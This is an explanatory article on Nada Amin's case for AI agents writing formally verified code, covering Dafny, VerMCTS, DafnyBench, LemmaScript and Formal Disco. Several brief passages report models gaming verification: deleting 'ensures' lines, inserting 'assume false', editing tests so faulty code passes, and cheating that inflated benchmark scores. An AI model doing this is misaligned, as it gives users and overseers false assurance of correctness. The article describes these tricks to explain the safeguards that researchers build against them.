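# Nada Amin on AI-written, formally verified code and safe AI

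## Nada Amin's case for verified code, and how verification works

Nada Amin is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on programming languages and artificial intelligence. She argues that AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now write more code than people can review, so the agents should also write proofs that their code is correct. In formal verification, a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) on every allowed input, and a separate program, the verifier, checks the proof.

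In an undated funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Amin writes that she wants the code "AI pushes to the Internet" to be "safe and bug-free". Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Disco*, a paper with Amin as a corresponding author, that this is urgent because tests cover only finitely many cases and people cannot review code by hand as fast as agents now produce it. In the abstract for a 2026 talk in Berlin, posted on Meetup, Amin adds that AI also makes verification on that scale possible.

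Amin's background is in programming languages. According to her Harvard SEAS homepage, she took bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT and then worked at Google on the compiler infrastructure behind Gmail. She wrote her PhD at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where she was on the team behind the programming language Scala. She lists her time there as 2011 to 2017, followed by Cambridge until 2019 and Harvard since. She has found soundness bugs, meaning cases where a system lets through an error it should rule out, in Java, Scala and several other systems. A colleague quoted in The Harvard Crimson on her appointment called the Java bug a serious flaw in the core of the language. In August 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Nada Amin* page listed her as an associate professor and described her goal as intelligent systems that are "correct by construction". She recently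 co-founded Midspiral with Fernanda Graciolli, a company that aims to bring verification to ordinary AI-assisted programming.

### Reading a verified program

Much of Amin's work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that finds much of each proof automatically. The Dafny website lists compilers to C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python, so programmers can use the verified code outside Dafny, and it mentions teams at Amazon among the language's users. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a test of language models that Amin co-authored, includes a short Dafny program, LinearSearch, that searches a list for the first item that meets a given condition. The comments after the double slashes are explanations added to the original.

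```
method LinearSearch<T>(a: array<T>, P: T -> bool) returns (n: int)  // list a, test P, answer n
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length                     // the answer is between 0 and the length
  ensures n == a.Length || P(a[n])               // it is the length, or item n passes
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])    // every item before n fails
{
  n := 0;                                        // start with the first item
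  while n != a.Length                            // carry on until the list runs out
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length                 // n has stayed in range so far
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> !P(a[i])   // everything passed over so far fails
  {
    if P(a[n]) { return; }                       // found one: stop and give back n
    n := n + 1;                                  // otherwise move to the next item
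  }
}
```

Positions count from 0, so a list of five items has positions 0 to 4, and the answer 5 means that nothing passed.

The three "ensures" lines are the specification. The first keeps the answer, n, in range. The second limits n to either the position of an item that passes or the length of the list. The third rules out any earlier item passing, so n is the position of the first item that passes, or the length of the list if none does. Without the third line, a method that always returned the length without looking at any item would meet the specification. A specification can also have "requires" lines, which state what the program may assume about its input. LinearSearch has none, so its guarantees hold for any list and any test.

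The two "invariant" lines are annotations that help the verifier find the proof, and they add nothing to the guarantee. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny needs invariants because it does not run the program. The list can be any length, so the verifier cannot follow the loop pass by pass. It reasons about one arbitrary pass, and the invariants must supply everything that earlier passes established. Without them, the verifier could establish little after the loop except that n has reached the length of the list, so it could not rule out that the loop had skipped a success.

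Once the invariants are in place, three things must be proved. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) states them for Dafny loops in general.

The invariants must hold at the start, when n is 0. That value is in range because no list has a negative length. No items come before position 0, so it is trivially true that all of them fail.

Each pass must preserve them. Suppose both hold and the loop has not finished, so n is not equal to the length. Since n is also no greater than the length, it must be smaller, and item n therefore exists. If that item fails the test, n goes up by one. The new n is still no greater than the length, and the items before it are the old ones, which all fail, plus the one that has just failed. (If the item passes, the method returns on the spot, and the invariants together with that success give all three "ensures"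 lines directly.)

Finally, the invariants and the condition that ends the loop must together imply the result. The loop ends only when n equals the length, which proves the second "ensures" line. The other two are identical to the invariants.

This is ordinary mathematical induction. Dafny must also show that the loop stops, which is easy here because each pass brings n one step closer to the length.

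To do this automatically, Dafny first translates the program into a simpler intermediate language called Boogie, as Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues explain in *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2026). For code s and a desired result Q, it then computes the weakest precondition wp(s, Q), which is the least that must be true beforehand for s to finish with Q true. For example, if s is n := n + 1 and Q is n <= a.Length, then wp(s, Q) is n + 1 <= a.Length. The verifier must then prove the formula P ⟹ wp(s, Q), where P stands for the "requires" clauses. It passes this formula to an automatic solver, usually Z3, and accepts the program if the solver can show that no counterexample exists.

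When the solver fails to verify a program, the program may still be correct. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a Dafny post about an annotation tool that Amin co-created, gives the example of a method that finds the integer square root of N by counting r upwards while (r+1)² is at most N. The code and specification are both correct, but Dafny cannot verify the method until someone adds the invariant that r² is at most N. A programmer who sees only the failure has to work out whether the code or the specification is wrong, or whether a hint such as this invariant is missing, and Bakšys and colleagues note that the solver gives little help with this.

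Even so, Dafny takes less work than a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq (now called Rocq), in which the user builds the proof step by step. Bakšys and colleagues compare Dafny and Lean on a 1959 olympiad problem, which is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. Their Dafny proof is an empty pair of brackets, because the solver proves the result without help, while the Lean proof is a couple of dozen lines of algebra.

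The proof of LinearSearch covers every list of every length, including the empty one, and any search condition, whereas testing it on a thousand lists would check only those thousand. This matters most for unusual cases that nobody thought to test. Loughridge and colleagues mention a security hole in Bash, a standard Unix command program, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

### The argument, step by step

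Proof is much stronger than testing, but programmers have mostly done without it, and the usual explanation is the work it takes. Amin's argument begins there. Loughridge and colleagues put the human work of verifying code at easily more than ten times the work of writing it. In CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to the Dafny post. Kleppmann (2025) gives the worst figures in *Prediction*, where he reports that seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert and seL4 both used proof assistants, and Dafny takes less work. But Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, and they say that verifiers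 of its kind remain rare in real projects because of the effort they take. This part of Amin's argument is empirical, and I know of no serious dispute about it.

Amin next argues that language models cut the cost. In 2024, *DafnyBench* started from the premise that AI would "soon" help greatly and might one day push the cost to near zero. Graciolli and Amin, in *You Don’t Know Jack About Formal Verification*, write as if that day has come, with AI "eliminating the cost of writing proofs". The most concrete observation behind this is in her Berlin abstract. She writes that since Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, a model given a lemma (a separately stated fact that a larger proof uses) can work on its own for thirty minutes and return a complete proof.

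That report comes from someone building a business on the method, so outside evidence is useful. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in a language called Ada/SPARK, including cryptography and the TLS 1.3 protocol that protects web traffic. The verifier proved 49,280 separate obligations. Together they showed that selected components compute the right thing, but for the rest they showed only that the code never hits a run-time error, which is a much weaker property. So agents can produce proofs in large numbers, though the number is little indication of how much each proof guarantees. People also still do some of the work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure in which a human reviews what the model is trying to prove and gives it strategic direction. The claim of "cutting" the cost seems to me well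 supported, but "eliminating" it is too strong.

Easily produced proofs are useful because the verifier checks them, so people don't have to. Suppose a model annotates LinearSearch with the invariant that every item before n *passes* the test. This is true at the start, when there are no such items, but becomes false in the first iteration that moves n forward, so Dafny rejects it. Wrong guesses only waste computing time, however many the model makes, which is why Amin can say that people need not trust the model.

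This step rests more on logic than on experiment, but it holds only under certain conditions. A model could get a program past Dafny by deleting an awkward "ensures" line or by inserting "assume false", from which anything follows. Loughridge and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model had left the specification unchanged and had not used such tricks. The verifier must also be sound, and Amin lists Dafny among the systems in which she has found soundness bugs.

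People are still responsible for the specification. Poesia and colleagues say that humans can write or inspect it and then let the verifier check whether the code complies. Fernanda Graciolli, in *New open tool*, describes a similar long-term vision for the company, in which humans define what to build, AI implements it, and machines guarantee correctness. In LinearSearch, the three-line specification is hardly quicker to read than the few lines of code that do the searching. Reading the specification saves more time when a short rule governs a lot of code. Graciolli's example is the rule that the quantity in a shopping cart can never be negative, which a shopkeeper could read and agree to without seeing any of the program.

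This last step works only if the specification is right. If a person asks for the wrong thing, or forgets a line like the third one in LinearSearch, the proof will still succeed. Amin and Graciolli use the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a specification requires and what the person wanted, and better proof-writing doesn't close it.

### Her disagreement with other verification researchers

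In a funding application on Manifund, Amin says that most people in verification are working on the wrong problem. They train models to be better at proofs, often in mathematics, while agents keep publishing large amounts of buggy code, some of which becomes training data for the next models. Training on verification, she writes, "solves only a tiny sliver of the problem", because frontier models can already write the proofs "relatively easily" given the right tools. She thinks working developers lack a tool they could readily use. The application asks for money to build one, LemmaScript, which verifies programs in TypeScript, a language widely used for web applications.

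Her laboratory also trains models. The same application lists *Formal Disco*, then unreleased, as her current academic project. The project generates verified programs in bulk as training data, which the published paper justifies on the grounds that current models, "especially open-weight models" (those that anyone can download and run), are still limited at writing verified code. That is in some tension with the phrase "relatively easily".

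The two positions are partly compatible. The application is about the strongest commercial models with good tools, whereas the laboratory fine-tunes an open model, and there are good reasons to want open models that can do this even if the best closed ones already can. But the paper's complaint covers current models in general and treats open ones as worse. I read her criticism as a claim about where additional work would do the most good. Her evidence on that question is more than 20 case studies in TypeScript projects, which she presents as proof that the technology is ready to apply. However, the people who built the tool also ran the studies, and she says their findings about verification guiding development are anecdotal so far.

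## How a language model and a verifier write a program together

Amin's earlier approach to automatic programming used no language model. It used miniKanren, a small language in which programmers define relations instead of functions. An ordinary append function takes two lists and returns the joined list. The relational version connects all three lists without fixing which are inputs. In *Metaprogramming*, their notes on a lecture by Amin, Du and Dobis (2025) show that the same relation can join two lists or find every way to split a list in two.

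The same trick works on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter written as a relation connects a program to its result, so it can also run backwards from a desired result to a program. In the lecture's example, the definition of append has one expression missing. Given three examples of what append should return, miniKanren finds that the missing expression is the first item of the first list.

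William Byrd and Greg Rosenblatt built Barliman, an editor based on this idea. The programmer types some tests and a partial function, and the editor tries to fill in the rest. Its GitHub page, *Barliman* (2016), thanks Amin among dozens of others for suggestions and encouragement. Her own contributions are to miniKanren. In *Prolog-Style Meta-Programming miniKanren*, Amin, Byrd and Rompf gave the language ways to inspect and run its own programs. Amin also describes presenting a "staged" version in Odense, which she then developed with Byrd and two others.

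Staging reduces the time spent in slow interpreters. *Multi-stage Relational Programming* (Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues, 2025), which Amin co-authored, presents a way to compile the known part of a program once and interpret only the missing expression. This made most searches between 2 and 49 times faster when the programmer supplied a sketch or helper functions. The researchers also ran a proof checker backwards to find proofs. With staging, it found one proof in 1.1 seconds that it had not found after five minutes without staging. Each timing comes from a single run, and one benchmark became slower.

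Staging makes each candidate faster to try, but there are still too many candidates. Barliman could take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory to find a small fragment of code. In one example on its page, the missing expression was (cdr l), the list l without its first item, and Barliman had not found it after a minute or two. If the programmer typed "cdr" and left only its argument blank, Barliman would find the rest immediately. Language models are good at making partial guesses like this, and a good one removes most of the search.

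### VerMCTS: a search that the verifier guides

In *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes code and a verifier guides the search. The method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a large tree of choices and is best known from programs that play Go. Amin is the paper's last author, and Byrd is a co-author.

Each state in the search is the user's prompt plus a partial program. An action adds one line in Dafny, or one command in Coq, to the end of the program. A complete program scores +1 if the verifier accepts it and -1 if it doesn't, and an incomplete program scores 0.

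Incomplete programs are hard to judge. VerMCTS runs the verifier on them, whereas ordinary tree search might finish each one several times and see how the results turn out, which takes many computationally intensive calls to the language model. Sometimes the verifier can't judge the text yet. For example, the line "datatype Expr =" only begins a definition, so the model has to write another line. Once it adds "| Const(val: int)", the definition is complete and Dafny accepts it. VerMCTS then gives the extension +1 and adds it to the tree. If Dafny finds an error, VerMCTS discards the new text and records -1 for the state it extended. Either score also counts towards every state further up that branch.

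Discarding is safe as long as no later text can repair the error, which the paper takes to be true of any partial program that fails. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it means only that nothing has gone wrong so far. The score is therefore an optimistic bound:

```
v(s) ≥ E[ V*(s + a) ]
```

Here v(s) is the score, a is the text that the model adds to state s, and V* is the best final result still reachable. If the verifier rejects the text, V* is -1 and the score is exact. If it accepts the text, the score is +1, the highest possible result, so V* cannot exceed it. The paper's proof does not cover the case where the algorithm returns -1 because it has reached a limit on the number of additions, even though the text might have passed the verifier if continued.

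The search also needs a way to set how many alternatives the model writes at each point, because a small number may all be dead ends and a large number would waste computation on easy lines. VerMCTS gives each state an extra child called a "widen" node, which contains no code. When the search selects this node, the model writes another continuation from the parent.

Starting from the top of the tree, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of this formula:

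```
score(s) = p · c · √(log N_parent / N_s)  +  (sum of values at s) / N_s
```

N_s is the number of visits to the child, and N_parent is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is a bonus for children that the search has rarely visited, and the constant c sets the size of that bonus. The second term is the child's average result so far. The weight p is 1 for ordinary nodes and lower for widen nodes, so the search tends to go deeper. After tuning, the researchers set c to 3 and p for widen nodes to 0.1.

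The numbers below are invented, apart from those two settings. A parent has one ordinary child and one widen node, which has one visit and a value of 0. (The parent's visit count also includes its own first visit.) At first, six of the child's eight visits have ended in a pass. Then 18 more attempts below the child all fail.

| | Visits to parent | Visits to child | Child's score | Widen node's score |
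| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 10 | 8 | 1.609 + 0.500 = 2.109 | 0.455 |
| After 18 failures | 28 | 26 | 1.074 - 0.538 = 0.536 | 0.548 |

At first the child scores much higher than the widen node, so the search continues from the child's code. Failures then lower the child's average, and its bonus shrinks with each visit. After the eighteenth failure, the widen node scores slightly higher, so the model returns to the parent and tries a different line.

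### The 2024 test

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on nine problems in Dafny and six of the same problems in Coq, 15 in all. One is to write a function that removes additions of zero from an arithmetic expression and prove that this never changes the expression's value. Others involve binary search trees, traffic lights and list reversal. They used Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an open language model trained for programming.

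Here the model wrote the specification as well as the code, so it could have proved something easier than the task required. To catch this, the researchers added a check lemma that the model never saw. For a function that repeats an item n times, the check lemma states that the list has length n and that every entry is the right item. Its proof calls the model's own lemma, so the check fails if the model has proved too little. The safeguard is incomplete, because the paper's appendix contains only an empty check marked "TODO" for one of the two properties in the list-reversal problem.

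The first baseline sampled whole programs repeatedly until one passed. The second was a conventional tree search that judged partial programs by completing them. The third, Reflexion, showed the model the verifier's error messages and let it try again. All had the same limit on generated tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which is fairer than counting attempts because one tree search uses far more tokens than one sample.

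With a limit of 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS had an average success rate about 30 percentage points higher than repeated sampling. Its success rate in Dafny was roughly four times that of repeated sampling, which solved none of the Coq problems. Conventional tree search came second and Reflexion last. Every method failed on one of the Dafny problems and three of the six Coq problems.

The result is good evidence that checking partial programs helped this model, but it comes from few problems and one model that is now old. The researchers also tuned their settings on one of the test problems. The Coq prompts contained hints, which for the arithmetic problem spelled out the proof of each case. The method is also limited in Dafny, because the verifier may be unable to check a function until the model has finished it. In one example from the paper, the verifier doesn't detect a wrong clause near the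 top of a function until the last line.

### What changed by 2026

In the abstract for her July course at the FoPSS (2026) summer school, Amin describes the verifier as a source of "feedback, search guidance, and training signal", as well as a filter. VerMCTS used it mainly for search guidance. Current coding agents rely more on feedback. They read the errors, revise the proof and run the verifier again. This is close to Reflexion, the method that came last in the 2024 comparison. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggested that their model might be bad at responding to errors in rarely used languages, or at handling long prompts. Later models are much better at both, which probably explains most of the reversal.

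Amin has observed that models since Claude Opus 4.5 can work alone for thirty minutes and return a complete proof, and she describes how they do it. They start by assuming a lemma, which Dafny accepts for the moment without proof. In her Meetup abstract, she says that proofs in practice grow through intermediate "assume" statements, which the model then removes one at a time by proving them. For the arithmetic problem above, a model could assume that the case of adding two expressions works, check that the rest of the proof goes through, and then return to prove that case. The proof is incomplete until the model has removed every assumption.

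The *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* procedure uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a similar loop, with tests and measurements of the solver as extra feedback. It warns that proving each part separately is not enough, because the complete program must also verify under Dafny's normal settings.

Amin's team compared how models handle the same problem statements in Dafny and in Lean, using Loom and Velvet, which provide Dafny-like verification inside Lean. She reports that Dafny is "almost always easier" for models and that Lean is sometimes intractable. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites outside results for one model, Gemini-3-Flash, that also show Dafny to be easier. On 77 tasks with matching specifications, the model solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 7.8% in Lean.

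This is probably because Lean leaves more of the proof to its user. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* adds that a model must often search for the right lemmas. But Lean shows the model the state of the proof at every stage, which a purpose-built system can use. The system in *Goedel-Code-Prover* solved 62.3% of the same tasks in Lean. So Amin's comparison is a good guide to choosing a tool for a general coding agent, but it doesn't show that Lean is a worse language for automated proof.

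### From dafny-replay to LemmaScript

Amin and Graciolli's company, Midspiral, has built a series of tools around this loop. The first was dafny-replay, a testbed for web applications with verified logic. In Midspiral's first newsletter, from December 2025, Graciolli describes using dafny-replay to build a small working app with React, a common library for web interfaces. She calls herself a React developer, "not a formal verification expert".

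In March 2026 the company released lemmafit, which packages the method for Claude Code. The developer describes an app in ordinary language. According to Socket's *lemmafit* page, the agent writes the requirements and puts the app's logic in a Dafny file. A background program runs the verifier whenever that file changes. If the proof succeeds, the program compiles the logic to JavaScript and generates a TypeScript interface, which the agent connects to the buttons and screens. Fernanda Graciolli stresses in the launch note that the agent does not write the logic a second time in the user interface, where an unverified copy could behave differently.

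This works best for new projects, because the verified logic must first be written in Dafny. The running app also depends on Dafny's own data structures. In her April 2026 update, *LemmaScript, Discord, BugBash, and more!*, Graciolli gives these as the reasons for LemmaScript, which leaves the TypeScript in place and translates a copy of it into Dafny or Lean for checking. She credits Amin with building the compiler.

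The following example function, written in LemmaScript's style, looks for the number x in a list and returns its position, or -1 if x is absent.

```typescript
function find(arr: number[], x: number): number {
  //@ ensures \result >= -1 && \result < arr.length
  //@ ensures \result >= 0 ==> arr[\result] === x
  //@ type i nat
  let i = 0;
  while (i < arr.length) {
    //@ invariant 0 <= i && i <= arr.length
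    //@ decreases arr.length - i
    if (arr[i] === x) { return i; }
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The lines that begin with //@ are comments, so TypeScript ignores them. The two "ensures" lines are the specification, which requires that the result be either -1 or a valid position, and that any position returned contain x. A complete specification would add that -1 means x is absent. The "type" line makes i a whole number that is never negative, and the "decreases" line names a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which shows that the loop ends.

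Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* documentation describes the next steps. If the function is in a file called find.ts, the command "lsc gen" translates it into Dafny and produces two files. One, find.dfy.gen, is a plain translation that the tool can regenerate at any time. In the other, find.dfy, the model or a person adds whatever the proof still needs, such as assertions or lemmas. The command "lsc check" then runs the verifier.

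For this function, the proof should need nothing extra, because the reasoning is much the same as for LinearSearch.

Additions to find.dfy must not change or delete anything in the translation. This prevents a model from deleting an awkward "ensures" line, but the model could still add an assumption, so someone has to check for that.

Real functions can need far more help. In one case study on Midspiral's August 2026 list, the proof for code that orders tasks by their dependencies took 115 loop invariants and 23 helper lemmas. Of the list's 23 projects, 19 have proofs only in Dafny, which fits Amin's comparison of the two languages.

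### Does verification speed up development?

Amin writes in her Manifund application that, in her team's experience, verification guides development "definitely towards a better solution, and sometimes converging faster". The proposed explanation is that a failed proof gives the agent more information than a failed test. One of the two founders calls this a bet in *From Intent to Proof*, a forum thread that the user nextos started about the project, and says that verification can supply a "rationale for issues and repairs". The same founder has seen language models change a test so that faulty code passes, and warns that a model can do the same to a specification.

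Some case studies make the first half of the claim plausible. Rallly, an app for scheduling meetings, ranks each option by adding its "yes" and "if need be" votes, multiplying the total by 1,000 and adding the "yes" votes again to break ties. While trying to prove that this ranking works, Midspiral found that it can fail once an option has 1,000 "yes" votes, because the tiebreaker then adds as much to the score as an extra "if need be" vote. The flaw is real, though it would affect few meetings, and ordinary tests could easily miss it.

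There is no comparable evidence for the claim about speed. The case studies report how many proof obligations Dafny accepted, which doesn't show whether a project took more or less time than it would have without verification. Testing that would require agents to build the same software with and without the verifier. Amin calls the present evidence anecdotal and proposes to measure success rates, software quality and development time.

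Use outside the company could also provide evidence, but there are only small signs of it so far. *Verification and LLMs*, a lecture for a university course on AI-assisted software engineering, includes an exercise in building "AI Tinder" with lemmafit. Socket's page for a June 2026 version of the tool shows 18 downloads a week.

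## How well models write verified code, and what they learn from

Midspiral's case studies show what its founders can do with a frontier model and tools they built. Benchmarks give a more general picture because they test many models on the same problems under fixed rules. Before Amin and her co-authors released DafnyBench, the two largest benchmarks for verified code had only 66 and 153 programs.

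### DafnyBench and the programs that need no help

DafnyBench has 782 programs from three sources. Loughridge and colleagues took 556 from GitHub. They started with about 15,000 public Dafny files, removed near-duplicates, and kept only files that verified and contained both a specification and annotations. Another 62 are textbook programs from the Clover benchmark. The last 164 are Python exercises that other researchers had translated into Dafny with GPT-4.

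The team deleted every assertion and loop invariant from the code and asked a model to add enough of its own for Dafny to verify the program. LinearSearch, for example, would lose its two "invariant" lines, with nothing to mark where they had been. The model's annotations could differ from the originals, but it could not change the specification or use tricks such as "assume false". It had ten attempts and received Dafny's error message after each failure.

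Claude 3 Opus did best, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 59.8%. But Dafny verified 26.9% of the programs with no annotations and no model at all, so only the other 73.1% needed help. If Claude got all the easy programs right, its success rate on the rest was:

```
(67.8 - 26.9) / (100 - 26.9)  =  40.9 / 73.1  ≈  56%
```

If it broke any easy programs by adding a wrong annotation, it scored slightly above 56% on the rest. The correction matters most for weak models such as CodeLlama 7B, which scored 28.0%, only about one point more than Dafny alone.

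Error messages helped only modestly. The best models solved about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and levelled off at about 65% by the fifth. Success rates fell as programs grew longer and needed more annotation.

Loughridge and colleagues name two main limits of DafnyBench. Most of its programs were already public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can turn a plain-language description into a formal specification, which they call a demanding and crucial skill.

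### Writing the code as well as the proof

DafnyBench supplies the code, but an agent building new software has to write it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave models a formal specification and asked for both the program and its proof, a task they call vericoding. For LinearSearch, the model would receive the first line and the three "ensures" lines and have to write the rest.

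The paper's 13 authors include Max Tegmark of MIT, who wrote DafnyBench with Amin, but not Amin herself. Her connection to the paper is DafnyBench, which is one of the new benchmark's nine sources. The team also reran the original DafnyBench test on newer models.

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the team's quality checks. On most tasks, models had five attempts and saw error messages between them. Together, nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model in Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1, with 67.5%, while GPT-5 led in Verus with 30.9% and in Lean with 17.9%. Pooling models is a reasonable strategy when a verifier checks the answers, but it costs more than using one.

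Some successes were also easier than intended. The team checked a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

Writing the code adds work, but it also lets the model choose an algorithm that will be simple to prove correct, and change the algorithm if the proof fails. On balance the task still seems harder. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of the original DafnyBench, but only 67% of the vericoding tasks made from DafnyBench programs. The comparison is rough, because the model had half as many attempts at the vericoding tasks, which also left out the helper lemmas.

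The paper's abstract reports that success on "pure Dafny verification", meaning the original DafnyBench task, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% combines results from several models, while the 68% comes from one. For single models, the rise was from 68% to 89%, which is still large. By the same calculation as before, success on programs that needed help rose from about 56% to 85%.

### Scores in 2026

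Scores on DafnyBench are now close to the maximum. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports over 85% for two Claude Sonnet models with extra tools, and notes that cheating had inflated some earlier scores. The highest published score for a single model is 92.7%, which *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 20 attempts. Its system gives the model the verifier's errors and running notes on what it learned from earlier attempts.

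Their results also show where much of the progress has come from. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% of DafnyBench, almost exactly what the best models managed at their first attempt in 2024. Inside AxDafny it reached 88.9%. So this model's advantage over its predecessors lies mostly in what it can do with feedback, although AxDafny's notes and other tools deserve some of the credit. (Gemini was also better at the first attempt, with 68.5%.)

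| Model | Attempts | All 782 programs | Programs that needed help (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | 10 | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 10 | 89.2% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny, 2026 | 20 | 92.7% | 90% |

Writing new programs left more room for improvement. Breen and colleagues also translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications, and AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, including 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 alone solved 11.6% in one attempt. Of AxDafny's 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed the competition's original tests and 43 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit running time, and a slow program is often easier to prove correct.

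By October, newer models had done much better on proofs for existing code. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems in Rust. In the benchmark's original test, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved only 13.95% of the solutions correct in one attempt with Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

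The two results differ in several ways. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and it could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions of each proof. The team therefore also ran the Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 49 of them with up to ten attempts, including 18 on the first attempt. Those Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them. The Lean result is stronger evidence because no Lean proofs of the theorems existed. It also means that the 27% for Lean in 2025 is a poor guide to what models can do in Lean now.

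Competition problems are short and self-contained, unlike most working software. VeruSAGE-Bench comes closest to testing agents on real projects, with 849 proof tasks drawn from eight open-source Verus projects. According to *SeVerus* (2026), the best agent in the original study solved more than 80% of them. But *SeVerus* questions how well such benchmarks represent projects that don't yet have supporting proof material. An agent starting from scratch has to work out which lemmas it needs.

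Models' results on writing specifications, which DafnyBench doesn't test, vary widely. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working specifications and annotations for 98.2% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs, within eight attempts and with tests to expose weak specifications. On the Rust benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a description in one attempt 48% of the time.

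### The shortage of examples

Language models learn programming languages from examples, and verified code is rare. When Breen and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026, they found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. Many of those Dafny files are duplicates or do not verify, which is why DafnyBench includes so few of them.

Amin has models write the missing examples and uses the verifier to discard the bad ones. She first tried this on a small scale with *dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024), a tool in which a model suggests an annotation and the program tries it in every possible place until Dafny accepts it. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the tool could verify 15.7% of 83 test programs. Training the model on 1,000 human-written programs made no difference. The team then spent $10 to have GPT-4o write 699 more,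 and training on both sets raised the score to 50.6%. Adding the GPT-4o programs did not improve CodeLlama 7B's score over training on the human-written programs alone, so the benefit depended on the model.

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, starting from programming problems that already had Python solutions and producing about 2,700 verified Dafny programs. Training on them raised another small open model's score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9%. This method needs a supply of existing problems, whereas Amin's group wants a system that can keep generating new ones.

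### Formal Disco

That system is *Formal Disco*, which Poesia and colleagues published in July 2026. It has produced more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for C. Three kinds of worker, each a language model with its own instructions, share a list of tasks:

- An initiator reads the description of a random GitHub project and up to two excerpts from the language's manual, then writes a small verified program loosely inspired by them.
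- A fixer takes a program that failed, reads the errors and tries to repair it. The system drops the task after three failed attempts.
- An extender takes a program that works and adds something, such as a new method or lemma. If the result verifies, it goes back on the list for further extension, and if not, it goes to a fixer.

This division of labour allows longer programs. When one agent had to write each program in a single session, the programs averaged 85 lines and the longest had 128. With three workers, they averaged 268 lines and the longest had more than 3,000.

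The random project descriptions keep the subjects varied. Without them, Claude kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees, and the share of attempts that produced a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%.

**Measuring variety.** A million copies of one program would be useless as training data, so the researchers needed a measure of variety. They chose entropy, a standard quantity from information theory. For a feature f of the programs in a dataset D, such as how deeply their loops are nested, it is:

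```
H(f, D) = - Σ P(v) · log P(v)
```

P(v) is the share of programs in which the feature has the value v, and the sum runs over all values. The quantity -log P(v) is called the surprisal of a program with that value. It is large when the value is rare, and entropy is the average surprisal over the dataset. Here is an invented set of eight programs, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is bits:

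| Loop nesting | Programs | Share | Surprisal of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loops | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Single loops only | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Two deep | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Three deep | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The entropy is (4×1 + 2×2 + 3 + 3) / 8 = 1.75 bits. It would be 0 if none of the programs had loops, and 3 bits, the maximum for eight programs, if all eight had different values. Copying the whole set ten times would not change the entropy.

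**Training on the rarest third of successful programs.** Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did the first round, and the researchers trained an open model, Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, on the results. Qwen did the later rounds, and they retrained it after each one on everything produced so far. Rewarding only success could have taught Qwen to write trivial programs that always verify, so they ranked the successful programs by surprisal, or how unusual they were, on each of four features: the number of annotations per method, the size of lemmas, the size of methods and the arrangement of loops. Each program kept its best rank of the four, and only the top third went into training. A program with ordinary loops but an unusually long lemma could still qualify.

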